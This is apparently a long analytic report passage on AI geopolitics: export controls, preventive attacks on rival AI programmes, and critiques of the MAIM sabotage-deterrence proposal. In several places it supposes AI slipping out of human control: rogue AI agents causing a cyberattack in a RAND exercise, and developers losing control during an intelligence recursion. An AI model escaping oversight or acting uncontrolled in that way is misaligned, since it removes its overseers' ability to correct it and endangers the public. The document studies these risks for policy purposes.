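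Export controls are most likely to make a country more determined to build its own substitute if it is rich enough to do so, already wanted one, and regards the supplier as a military rival. China meets all three conditions. American controls have probably slowed its AI developers by months or more, while giving its chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. This benefits the United States if the next few years are decisive, but may hurt it if the competition lasts for decades.

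How export controls affect states and companies that are not American rivals largely depends on whether complying with American conditions brings a reliable supply of chips. G42 gave up Chinese hardware because it expected American chips in return. If each new rule adds another condition for the Emirates, other governments will have less reason to accept a similar deal, and Chinese chips will be able to attract them even if American ones are better.

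## When would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

American export controls have slowed China's AI developers but have not left them far behind. A government that fears a rival's progress and has no more technology to withhold could bomb the rival's data centres, corrupt its software or kill its researchers. No state is publicly known to have done any of this to stop a rival's frontier AI programme, so the evidence has to come from theory, nuclear history, war games and attacks made for other reasons.

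### Why a peaceful deal can fail

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave several reasons why they might still fight. One is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

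Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 and that a war would cost each of them 10. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 60 from fighting. State B has a weapons programme that will cut A's chance to 20% next year. B could then expect 70 from a war and would not settle for less, which would leave A with at most 30. B would promise A 65 to avoid a war now, because B can expect only 20 from fighting today. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise next year, so A attacks.

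Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. A state that gains strength slowly can offset each gain with an immediate concession to its rival. It cannot do this if the balance of power will change a great deal before it can concede enough. An intelligence explosion would be a shift of this kind, while AI that spreads gradually would leave time for bargaining. This weakens Sarah Kreps's argument that a faster race would be safer. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also make the shift in power more abrupt.

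B might also give up its programme if it knew that A would attack. Debs and Monteiro therefore argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that preventive wars tend to happen when the threatened state cannot tell what its rival is doing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear programme that Iraq had already abandoned. A state could make a similar mistake about AI, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are training.

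### A condition for attack

A second formula helps to separate the parts of the decision. Like the rule for building in the section on nuclear weapons, it is an invented illustration. A state attacks if

q × s × L > C

Here q is the chance that the rival's programme yields a decisive advantage, and s is the chance that an attack prevents this. L is the attacker's loss if the rival gets the advantage, and C is its loss from attacking, including losses from any retaliation.

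| Situation | q | s | L | C | Benefit (q × s × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme looks fairly harmless | 0.3 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 12 | Refrain |
| The programme looks dangerous | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 24 | Attack |
| Dangerous, but spread over many sites | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 12 | Refrain |
| Dangerous, but the rival can retaliate severely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 24 | Refrain |
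| Fairly harmless, but cheap to sabotage | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 | Attack |

The first two rows differ only in the attacker's estimate of q. With these values of s, L and C, the state attacks if it estimates q to be above 0.5, so two advisers who agree about everything else could recommend opposite policies if one estimates q at 0.4 and the other at 0.6.

The last row shows why sabotage may be much more common than war. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that defences discourage an attacker only if attacking has a downside. If a cyberattack has almost none, a government may try it even when it will probably fail.

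The formula compares an attack only with doing nothing. A real government could also spend more on its own programme, tighten export controls or steal the rival's work, and would attack only if attacking looked better than all of these.

### Would the rival gain a decisive advantage?

Fearon thinks q is too low to justify an attack on a rival's AI programme, because nuclear weapons allow a weak state to resist a strong one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter a lot, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk, and the weaker side may win if it cares more.

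He also considers the opposite assumption, that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Racing for it would then make no sense. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, because people could not safely trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. South Korea or Germany would have to rely on another state's nuclear arsenal to resist an enemy with AGI, so they have more to lose. But neither could attack an American or Chinese programme without unacceptable harm to itself, so their fear is unlikely to lead to a strike.

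A leader who has never read Fearon may put q much higher than Fearon does, and the decision to attack depends on the leader's estimate. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks whether people who advise governments should tell officials how powerful AI may become, since officials who believe it have more reason to consider an attack. He writes that most people would say advisers obviously should, but he does not think this settles the matter. But officials who know little about AI would be badly prepared for its other dangers.

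An attack would also be hard to time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. A government that struck early might start a war over an AI product that only writes better software. If it waited for certainty, the rival might already have AI good enough to block the attack.

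RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concludes that uncertainty about what AGI can do might make the pressure to strike especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

### What could an attack achieve, and what would it cost?

Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack on an AI programme, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models and the people who work on them. An attacker could use missiles, sabotage, cyberattacks, assassination or threats.

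Destroying chips may delay a programme without ending it. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If an attack destroyed half of that capacity and OpenAI could replace the lost half as fast as it was first installed, the company would lose about seven months, which is close to America's lead over China in test scores. Similar losses at every leading American company might let China catch up, but the companies would still have their engineers and could keep copies of their models' weights in many places.

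An attack on TSMC's factories in Taiwan could delay American developers for much longer, because they could not easily buy replacement chips. But it would also damage the economies of most countries that use advanced chips, probably including the attacker's.

The value of delaying a rival depends on how soon AGI will arrive. A seven-month delay might decide who gets AGI first if it is a year away and brings a lasting advantage, but if it is ten years away, the victim has time to recover and retaliate. A government that expects to need repeated strikes must also weigh the downsides of each one.

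The means available affect whether leaders consider an attack at all. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a forum post about a model of strikes on data centres, argues that "will to strike is downstream of capability to strike." According to the post, if stopping Chinese AI took a land invasion, Congress would not vote for one even with proof that President Xi planned world domination, but a single drone strike that could achieve the same result would be much more tempting.

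The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes a large attack much riskier. Mueller thinks these arsenals do much to prevent one, since crippling the American AI industry with bombs or missiles would take more than a few small strikes. A subtle or limited attack would probably not provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can know in advance how far it could go without provoking one.

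The threat of a matching attack may not deter a state that is losing the race, because its own programme is worth less than the one it would destroy. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen in chess. The defender would have to threaten something the attacker values more, but the attacker may doubt that the defender would escalate. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous is even harder to deter, though an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to matter.

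Better defences would lower s, but developers would have to pay for them in advance and work somewhat more slowly. Guards, isolated networks and duplicate sites are of limited use if an attacker can find one weak point, such as a power station. The next section discusses MAIM, a proposal to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

China may also have little interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if it expects to use the technology better than they do. It would then gain more from spying on American laboratories than from destroying them.

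### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They consider four variables, which according to Import AI are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

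The first variable affects both q and L. The second and third correspond to s and C, although Burdette and Demelash do not use this formula. The fourth affects L, because a state loses little when a friendly country grows stronger. The United States did not bomb Britain's nuclear programme, and it would probably respond less violently to British AGI than to Chinese AGI.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely. They think an attack is more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one.

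The conditions they consider most dangerous help explain the first judgement. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and the danger is greatest if they also believe that this will happen quickly and that the first mover will keep its advantage. As an illustration, if each of these four beliefs independently had an even chance of taking hold, all four would take hold only one time in sixteen. The chance could be higher because the beliefs tend to go together. Leaders would also need an attack that would work and whose consequences they could accept.

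The formula can also show why a leader might be more willing to attack than a follower. In the second row below, q is the chance that the rival would end the leader's monopoly. The values are invented.

| Attacker's aim | q | s | L | C | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follower wants to prevent a monopoly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 12 | Refrain |
| A leader wants to keep its monopoly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 24 | Attack |

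The follower must guess whether AGI will be decisive, and it would be attacking a stronger opponent. The leader has already seen what AGI can do and can use it to find targets and defend itself, which raises s and lowers C. The leader has less to lose by not attacking, because a rival that catches up would end its monopoly without necessarily dominating the leader, but in this example the other differences matter more.

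The result changes if the follower has nuclear weapons that survive the attack. If C were 60, the leader would refrain too. The leader might also see no need for force if its AI improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, or if it can stop a rival by withholding chips.

A latecomer's risk of attack depends on timing. A small programme is hardly worth attacking before anyone has AGI, because few people expect it to succeed. It could become an obvious target once another state has AGI and the latecomer is close to matching it. The risk is greatest for a latecomer with neither nuclear weapons nor a patron.

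In the nuclear cases, a patron could shield a client from rivals while the client built a bomb. If the United States had a monopoly on AGI, an ally building its own would need protection from the United States itself, which no American guarantee could provide. The United States would be unlikely to bomb Canada or France, since it could restrict chip sales or trade with far less harm to itself. An ally of China, or a state with no ally, would have more reason to fear an attack.

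Under the earlier rule for building, a higher chance of attack or punishment, a, makes building less attractive. If the state in that example doubts its patron and cannot rent a foreign model, it builds only if a is below 18%. A government that expects the risk to rise as it nears AGI might therefore decide never to begin. Or it might rush to finish before the leading state can stop it, which would give others more reason to attack.

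### What happened to nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, as well as cases in which a state considered attacking but held back. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the target before, if the two had very different foreign policy interests, or if the target had a highly autocratic government.

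The United States and China fit this pattern fairly well, since they fought each other in Korea and still disagree about many things. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied threats to states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Their findings may help explain which states would consider attacking an AI programme, though they cannot show how often one nuclear-armed state would attack another.

In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviets were not interested, the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States and China began to mend their relations a few years later, so the rivalry that had made an attack seem attractive was less permanent than it had seemed.

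Most of the attacks that were carried out happened during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War to hinder German research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A state already at war has less to lose by attacking another target, so C is lower.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known peacetime attack on a nuclear programme. Supporters say it blocked Iraq's path to a plutonium bomb, and Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and was subject to international inspections. After the attack, Iraq began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium.

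Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to re-examine the case in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She concludes that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also made it more determined to get nuclear weapons and led it to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

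It is hard to know what Iraq would have done without the attack. Saddam Hussein had wanted a nuclear option for years and might have started a weapons programme anyway. Syria, by contrast, is not known to have rebuilt its programme after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. It had less money and expertise of its own than Iraq, and a civil war began in 2011.

An attack could also strengthen the target's resolve by turning a commercial AI programme into the kind the attacker feared. Most frontier developers are companies seeking a profit, and some investors would leave after an attack. The target's government might then take over the work, guard it as a military secret and continue even if it lost money. In the formula, s should therefore measure the attack's effect on the rival's whole effort over several years, including anything it builds in response.

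### What players do in war games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race for "radically transformative" AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the exercise typically has four teams, which play governments and other leading actors.

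Races in the game often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators became much more worried about direct military conflict as they ran more sessions.

The players' behaviour seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash, who think an attack to preserve a monopoly is more likely than an attack to prevent one. But the attacks in this storyline came before the winner deployed its AI, so they show little about what a leader would do once it had a monopoly to protect. Players about to lose may also take risks that a real president would refuse, because nobody dies if they are wrong.

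Some other patterns in the games suggest that force would have limited effect. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it. Theft of model weights or technical secrets was one of the most common events, and a state that can steal a model has less need to destroy the data centre that holds it. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which would leave no single winner to attack.

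These findings come from three senior facilitators who had helped shape the exercise and who answered structured questions from an independent expert. "Often" is therefore their impression. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to make players more aware of catastrophic AI risks, and its rules put them in a race from the start. The sessions show how a race can lead to an attack, but not how likely that is.

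*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise for groups of 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers and knowledge. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack. They did not know who was responsible until the second half, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

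The players favoured very different and sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Their disagreement matters for preventive attack because a government could strike back at the wrong country after an accident or anonymous sabotage. All the players were on the American side, with no opposing team to respond. The scenario also gave them no rival programme to attack, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have started a preventive war.

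### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres during its war with the United States. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain.

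Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that the strikes interrupted banking, payments and ride-sharing, and that Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted ten days later.

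Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, which conflicts with the report that only debris hit it. Iran may have claimed an accidental hit as a planned one. Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres?* also finds it unclear whether that strike was deliberate. It cites a Financial Times report that another Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April.

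Iran may have chosen its targets partly because of their connection to AI. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that Iranian state media threatened American technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, on 31 March.

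But Iran said it struck the Bahrain site because the site helped American forces in a war already under way. None of these reports gives evidence that Iran wanted to stop anyone from training a frontier model, and the services known to have failed were ordinary cloud services. The strikes are best understood as wartime attacks on an enemy's infrastructure, so they are weak evidence that a state at peace would attack a rival's AI programme out of fear of AGI.

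Iran's drone strikes are better evidence about the physical risk to data centres. A few drones put large, expensive sites out of action for days, and Iran faced few additional consequences because it was already at war. A developer with data centres on several continents could move its most important work after such a strike, but the Emirates cannot move Stargate UAE. If the cluster serves American companies or forces, Iran may treat it as an American target in another war.

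## Can a threat of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

A government that is ready to sabotage a rival's AI programme might never have to, if the rival knows this and holds back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its deterrence proposal on this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

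Rivals would have two reasons to fear a project to build superintelligence. If its makers kept control of the system, they could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including ways to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If they lost control, the system could threaten everyone, including their allies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, adds that promises would not calm these fears. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

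Both fears are greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without people. This could start an intelligence explosion, and people would be supervising the systems least while the systems were changing fastest.

A state could escalate its response in steps. It might begin with spying, then secretly interfere with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres if those failed. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to give the other side a chance to back down.

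Threats like these could start a war by mistake, so the paper proposes measures to make them more stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not accept and how they might escalate. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not fortify them heavily. The inspections and chip checks described earlier would help them verify what their rivals were doing.

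### A description and a proposal

The paper claims that MAIM describes the present situation, because rivals already have the means and motive to sabotage a bid for superintelligence. It also argues that governments should preserve this mutual vulnerability and build rules around it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticised the paper for blurring these two claims. A state could accept that its rivals might attack and still decide that fortifying its data centres is safer than leaving them exposed.

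In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the first claim is to hold, with the United States as the leader and China making the threats. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months. If it did act, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give the first claim about a 25% chance of holding.

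| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but causes no long delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how dangerous partial success could be. The United States backs down in three out of five cases, and some of the others could become a major war. The figures also include no separate estimate for the best case for MAIM, in which the United States holds back before anyone attacks.

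*Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises but does not answer the question of why governments are not openly threatening one another's AI projects if MAIM already describes the world. One possible answer is that governments have the means to sabotage rival projects but not yet the motive, because none believes a rival is close to a recursion.

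### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently. Under MAD, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | The development of a dominant AI |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
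| The trigger | A launch, which is hard to mistake | Progress, which is gradual and partly hidden |
| The result | Almost certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |

MAD did not require either superpower to stop developing nuclear weapons, and both built thousands. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear trigger, certainty about who had attacked, and weapons that would survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks most of these features or has them only in doubtful form.

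Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state following MAIM acts first, disrupting a project before it finishes, and so does not need forces that can survive an attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been strained in practice. They add that MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

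This reply answers some of the seven points, but it leaves MAIM without the main source of MAD's stability. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Under MAD, neither superpower could expect to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the policy. Putting nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find gave that enemy less reason to strike early. Under MAIM, a data centre that rivals cannot find or damage removes the threat that is supposed to keep the peace. The Iranian example is also a poor guide to relations between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

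### Can rivals see progress?

A state can threaten to stop a dangerous project only if it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would probably focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres, and miss better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

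Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might fail to notice a powerful new method until it was too late. China would also have good reason to make its programme look weaker than it was, because a project that seems harmless is less likely to be attacked.

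American AI developers are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, according to Arnold, because their security is poor and their society is open, although there are at least a dozen American laboratories to watch. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, but many of them publish their models. If China could see much more of its rival's work than the United States could, the threat of sabotage would be less than fully mutual.

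Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause a war but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They think MAIM would reduce it by giving states leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because the threat meant to secure inspections is credible only if the state can already see when to carry it out. A state could avoid this circularity by threatening something else, such as a rival's other industries, but that would be a much broader form of coercion.

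A government could also treat a refusal to allow inspections as the offence. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that a rival that fortifies its projects and rejects transparency gives ample proof of hostile intent. But a company that wants to keep trade secrets or guard against thieves would do much the same. Fortification and secrecy would be more convincing evidence if the rival had agreed to inspections and then broken the agreement.

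### Is there a recognisable red line?

Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest drawing a red line at the start of a recursion, the point when thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Critics reply that a developer could approach this point through what Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing", a series of steps each too small to justify an attack.

A simple calculation supports both positions. Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating half of the work would double the pace, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times as fast. The tasks left to people limit the pace, so full automation could be a different kind of danger. But a laboratory at 90% and one at 99% might have the same chips, buildings and staff, so a foreign spy would have trouble telling them apart.

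The line may also be drawn too late. The MIRI essay points out that training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and that developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. A laboratory might therefore be able to start a recursion soon after an activity that everyone accepted. If the recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say, however, that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

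They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The threshold is unclear, but no one has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nobody would fire.

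Ambiguity works in these cases partly because the other side gives up little by staying well away from the line, as when a state refrains from attacking a power grid. An AI developer would give up much more by staying well away from automated research, since its competitors use AI to write code and run experiments every day. A vague line might stop the most reckless projects while still letting companies approach it gradually.

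The MIRI essay favors earlier limits that are easier to check, such as limits on making advanced chips or on how many a developer may gather in one place. These would give rivals more warning but would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier limits and think their proposed inspections could help enforce them.

### Would sabotage work, and would it last?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, so they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow the developer down.

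The MIRI essay expects most attacks to cause only a delay, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to a copy saved before the sabotage. Malicious software that damages hardware is also unlikely to reach every machine, because different companies use different kinds of chips and can switch them off once they notice an attack. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The essay's author has also seen the United States and China sabotage each other's projects in tabletop games without ever stopping AI development, though he has seen only a few games.

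Delaney suggests a kind of sabotage that could last longer. If China put hidden malicious code into an American model, or only claimed that it had, the United States might hesitate to use the model for military purposes. Even a superintelligence would give its owner less of an advantage if the owner was afraid to connect it to weapons.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raise a further objection in an earlier RAND essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

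A short formula shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Let V be the leader's extra gain from a monopoly, compared with holding back, and c the cost of trying for one. Let d be the chance that a rival stops the attempt, and P any further harm that the leader suffers if this happens. The leader does better to hold back if

d > (V − c)/(V + P)

The values below are invented, with c at 10.

| Extra gain from a monopoly (V) | Harm beyond the project (P) | Chance of stopping it must exceed |
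|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 40 | 0 | 75% |
| 40 | 100 | 21% |

In the first row, the threat affects only the project, and sabotage must be almost certain to work to deter the bid. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe this situation. Threatening further harm halves the required chance of success, so a state that doubts it can stop the project has a reason to threaten more than the project. The MIRI essay describes this as much more dangerous, because it turns a threat to make the project fail into a threat to punish the whole country.

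Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend more on defences and would have less left for research, which raises c in the formula. If c rose from 10 to 30, the required chance of successful sabotage in the first row would fall from 90% to 70%, which is still high.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

As discussed in the last section, a large attack between nuclear powers is unlikely, and their leaders know this. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a cyberattack on one crucial project or a cut in chip supplies could be enough. Threats of limited sabotage are therefore the most believable, but a large developer could also survive such sabotage most easily.

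The leader can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning to show that vague threats can deter, but the example also counts against them, because if fear of American retaliation protects the power grid, it could protect American data centres too.

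China might also doubt that it needs to act. Delaney thinks influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances that reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment brings total dominance. If Chinese leaders share that view, they have no reason to risk a war, and American leaders have little reason to expect them to.

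Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials learn more about AI, and point out that few people in 1930 could have imagined MAD. But governments developed their ideas about nuclear deterrence over many years, after seeing what the weapons could do. If a recursion takes only a few months, they may not have comparable time to learn. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. By then, though, deterrence would have failed to prevent a war.

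### Can escalation be contained?

Arnold's AI Frontiers essay describes how two frightened governments could push each other into an attack. Each knows that the other will strike if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja see the ladder as the main protection against this. A state would begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate. They also say MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since a developer that expects sabotage from someone has reason to be careful.

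These two arguments are hard to combine. Sabotage works as a warning only if the government being warned knows that it was sabotage, who did it and why. An American developer whose training run failed might blame a fault in its own software, or suspect Russia when China was responsible. In the RAND exercise described in the last section, players chose very different responses depending on whom they blamed. A state that wants to give a warning would have to admit what it did, at least in private, and would then face retaliation.

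Measures meant to keep attacks small could also make theft easier. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might choose not to protect laboratories against the most capable foreign spies, because rivals could then see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But a spy who can watch a project can often steal from it, which would undermine the paper's own aim of keeping models' weights from terrorists. Rivals would need to be able to observe a project without copying it, which probably means agreed inspections.

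Whether these risks are acceptable depends on what would happen without MAIM. Delaney compares an escalating war, a joint slowdown under the threat of sabotage, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Someone who thinks humans will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence unless development slows may accept some risk of war to slow it. Someone who expects control to be fairly easy, or who fears nuclear war more, would prefer to avoid threats of sabotage.

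### Stop, hide, disperse or hurry

A leader might stop if it believes the threat, but it has other options. Its choice depends largely on how long it needs to finish and how soon its rivals could notice and act.

Suppose a leader is a year from superintelligence and its rivals need four months to detect and disrupt the project. The leader is exposed for a long time and has good reason to negotiate. If it needs only three months, it can expect to finish first and may then be able to block any attack. The worst case may be one in between, where the leader needs six months but could finish in three by skipping safety tests. The threat of sabotage gives it a new reason to skip them, which would make losing control of the AI more likely, even though the threat is partly meant to prevent that.

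A project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide, but a leader could more easily hide what the chips are doing. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack, and expected that it would then back down, it might do best to avoid racing "visibly". Counting only buildings and chips under a treaty would not reveal a hidden race.

Dispersal means spreading a project over many sites so that no single attack can stop it. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy that would combine dispersal with fortified data centres, secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict. Large developers already use many sites for commercial reasons, so a government could build on what they have.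 But Delaney points out that the time and money spent on such defences might let China catch up. China would then have less reason to attack, because it would no longer fear falling behind.

The United States is most likely to stop if superintelligence still seems some way off, American projects are hard to protect, and China stops too. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged its projects while still racing. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. American leaders could then present the slowdown as a decision about safety, which would be easier to defend at home than giving in to a threat.

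MAIM's supporters mostly discuss what governments would do, but American companies run the leading projects. A company might be easier to deter than its government because it cannot threaten China with retaliation and would lose customers if an attack interrupted its services. But a serious threat might lead the government to take over the project, just as an actual attack might.

### Weak states and middle powers

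MAIM's threat of sabotage would be most credible against a state that cannot retaliate. As in the nuclear cases, a weak state without a patron would have to take the threat seriously, while an ally of a nuclear power would have some protection. But few weak states could attempt a frontier project, and one that only hoped to catch up would not be close to dominance. Rivals would have more reason to sabotage a small project if they thought its developers were careless enough to lose control of a dangerous system.

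A militarily strong state that is weak in AI is more likely to make the threat. Russia has nuclear weapons and capable hackers but no leading AI developer. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot hope to win by competing. Russia also has little AI development that others could sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger, and might increase it if Russia expected the two to share the lead.

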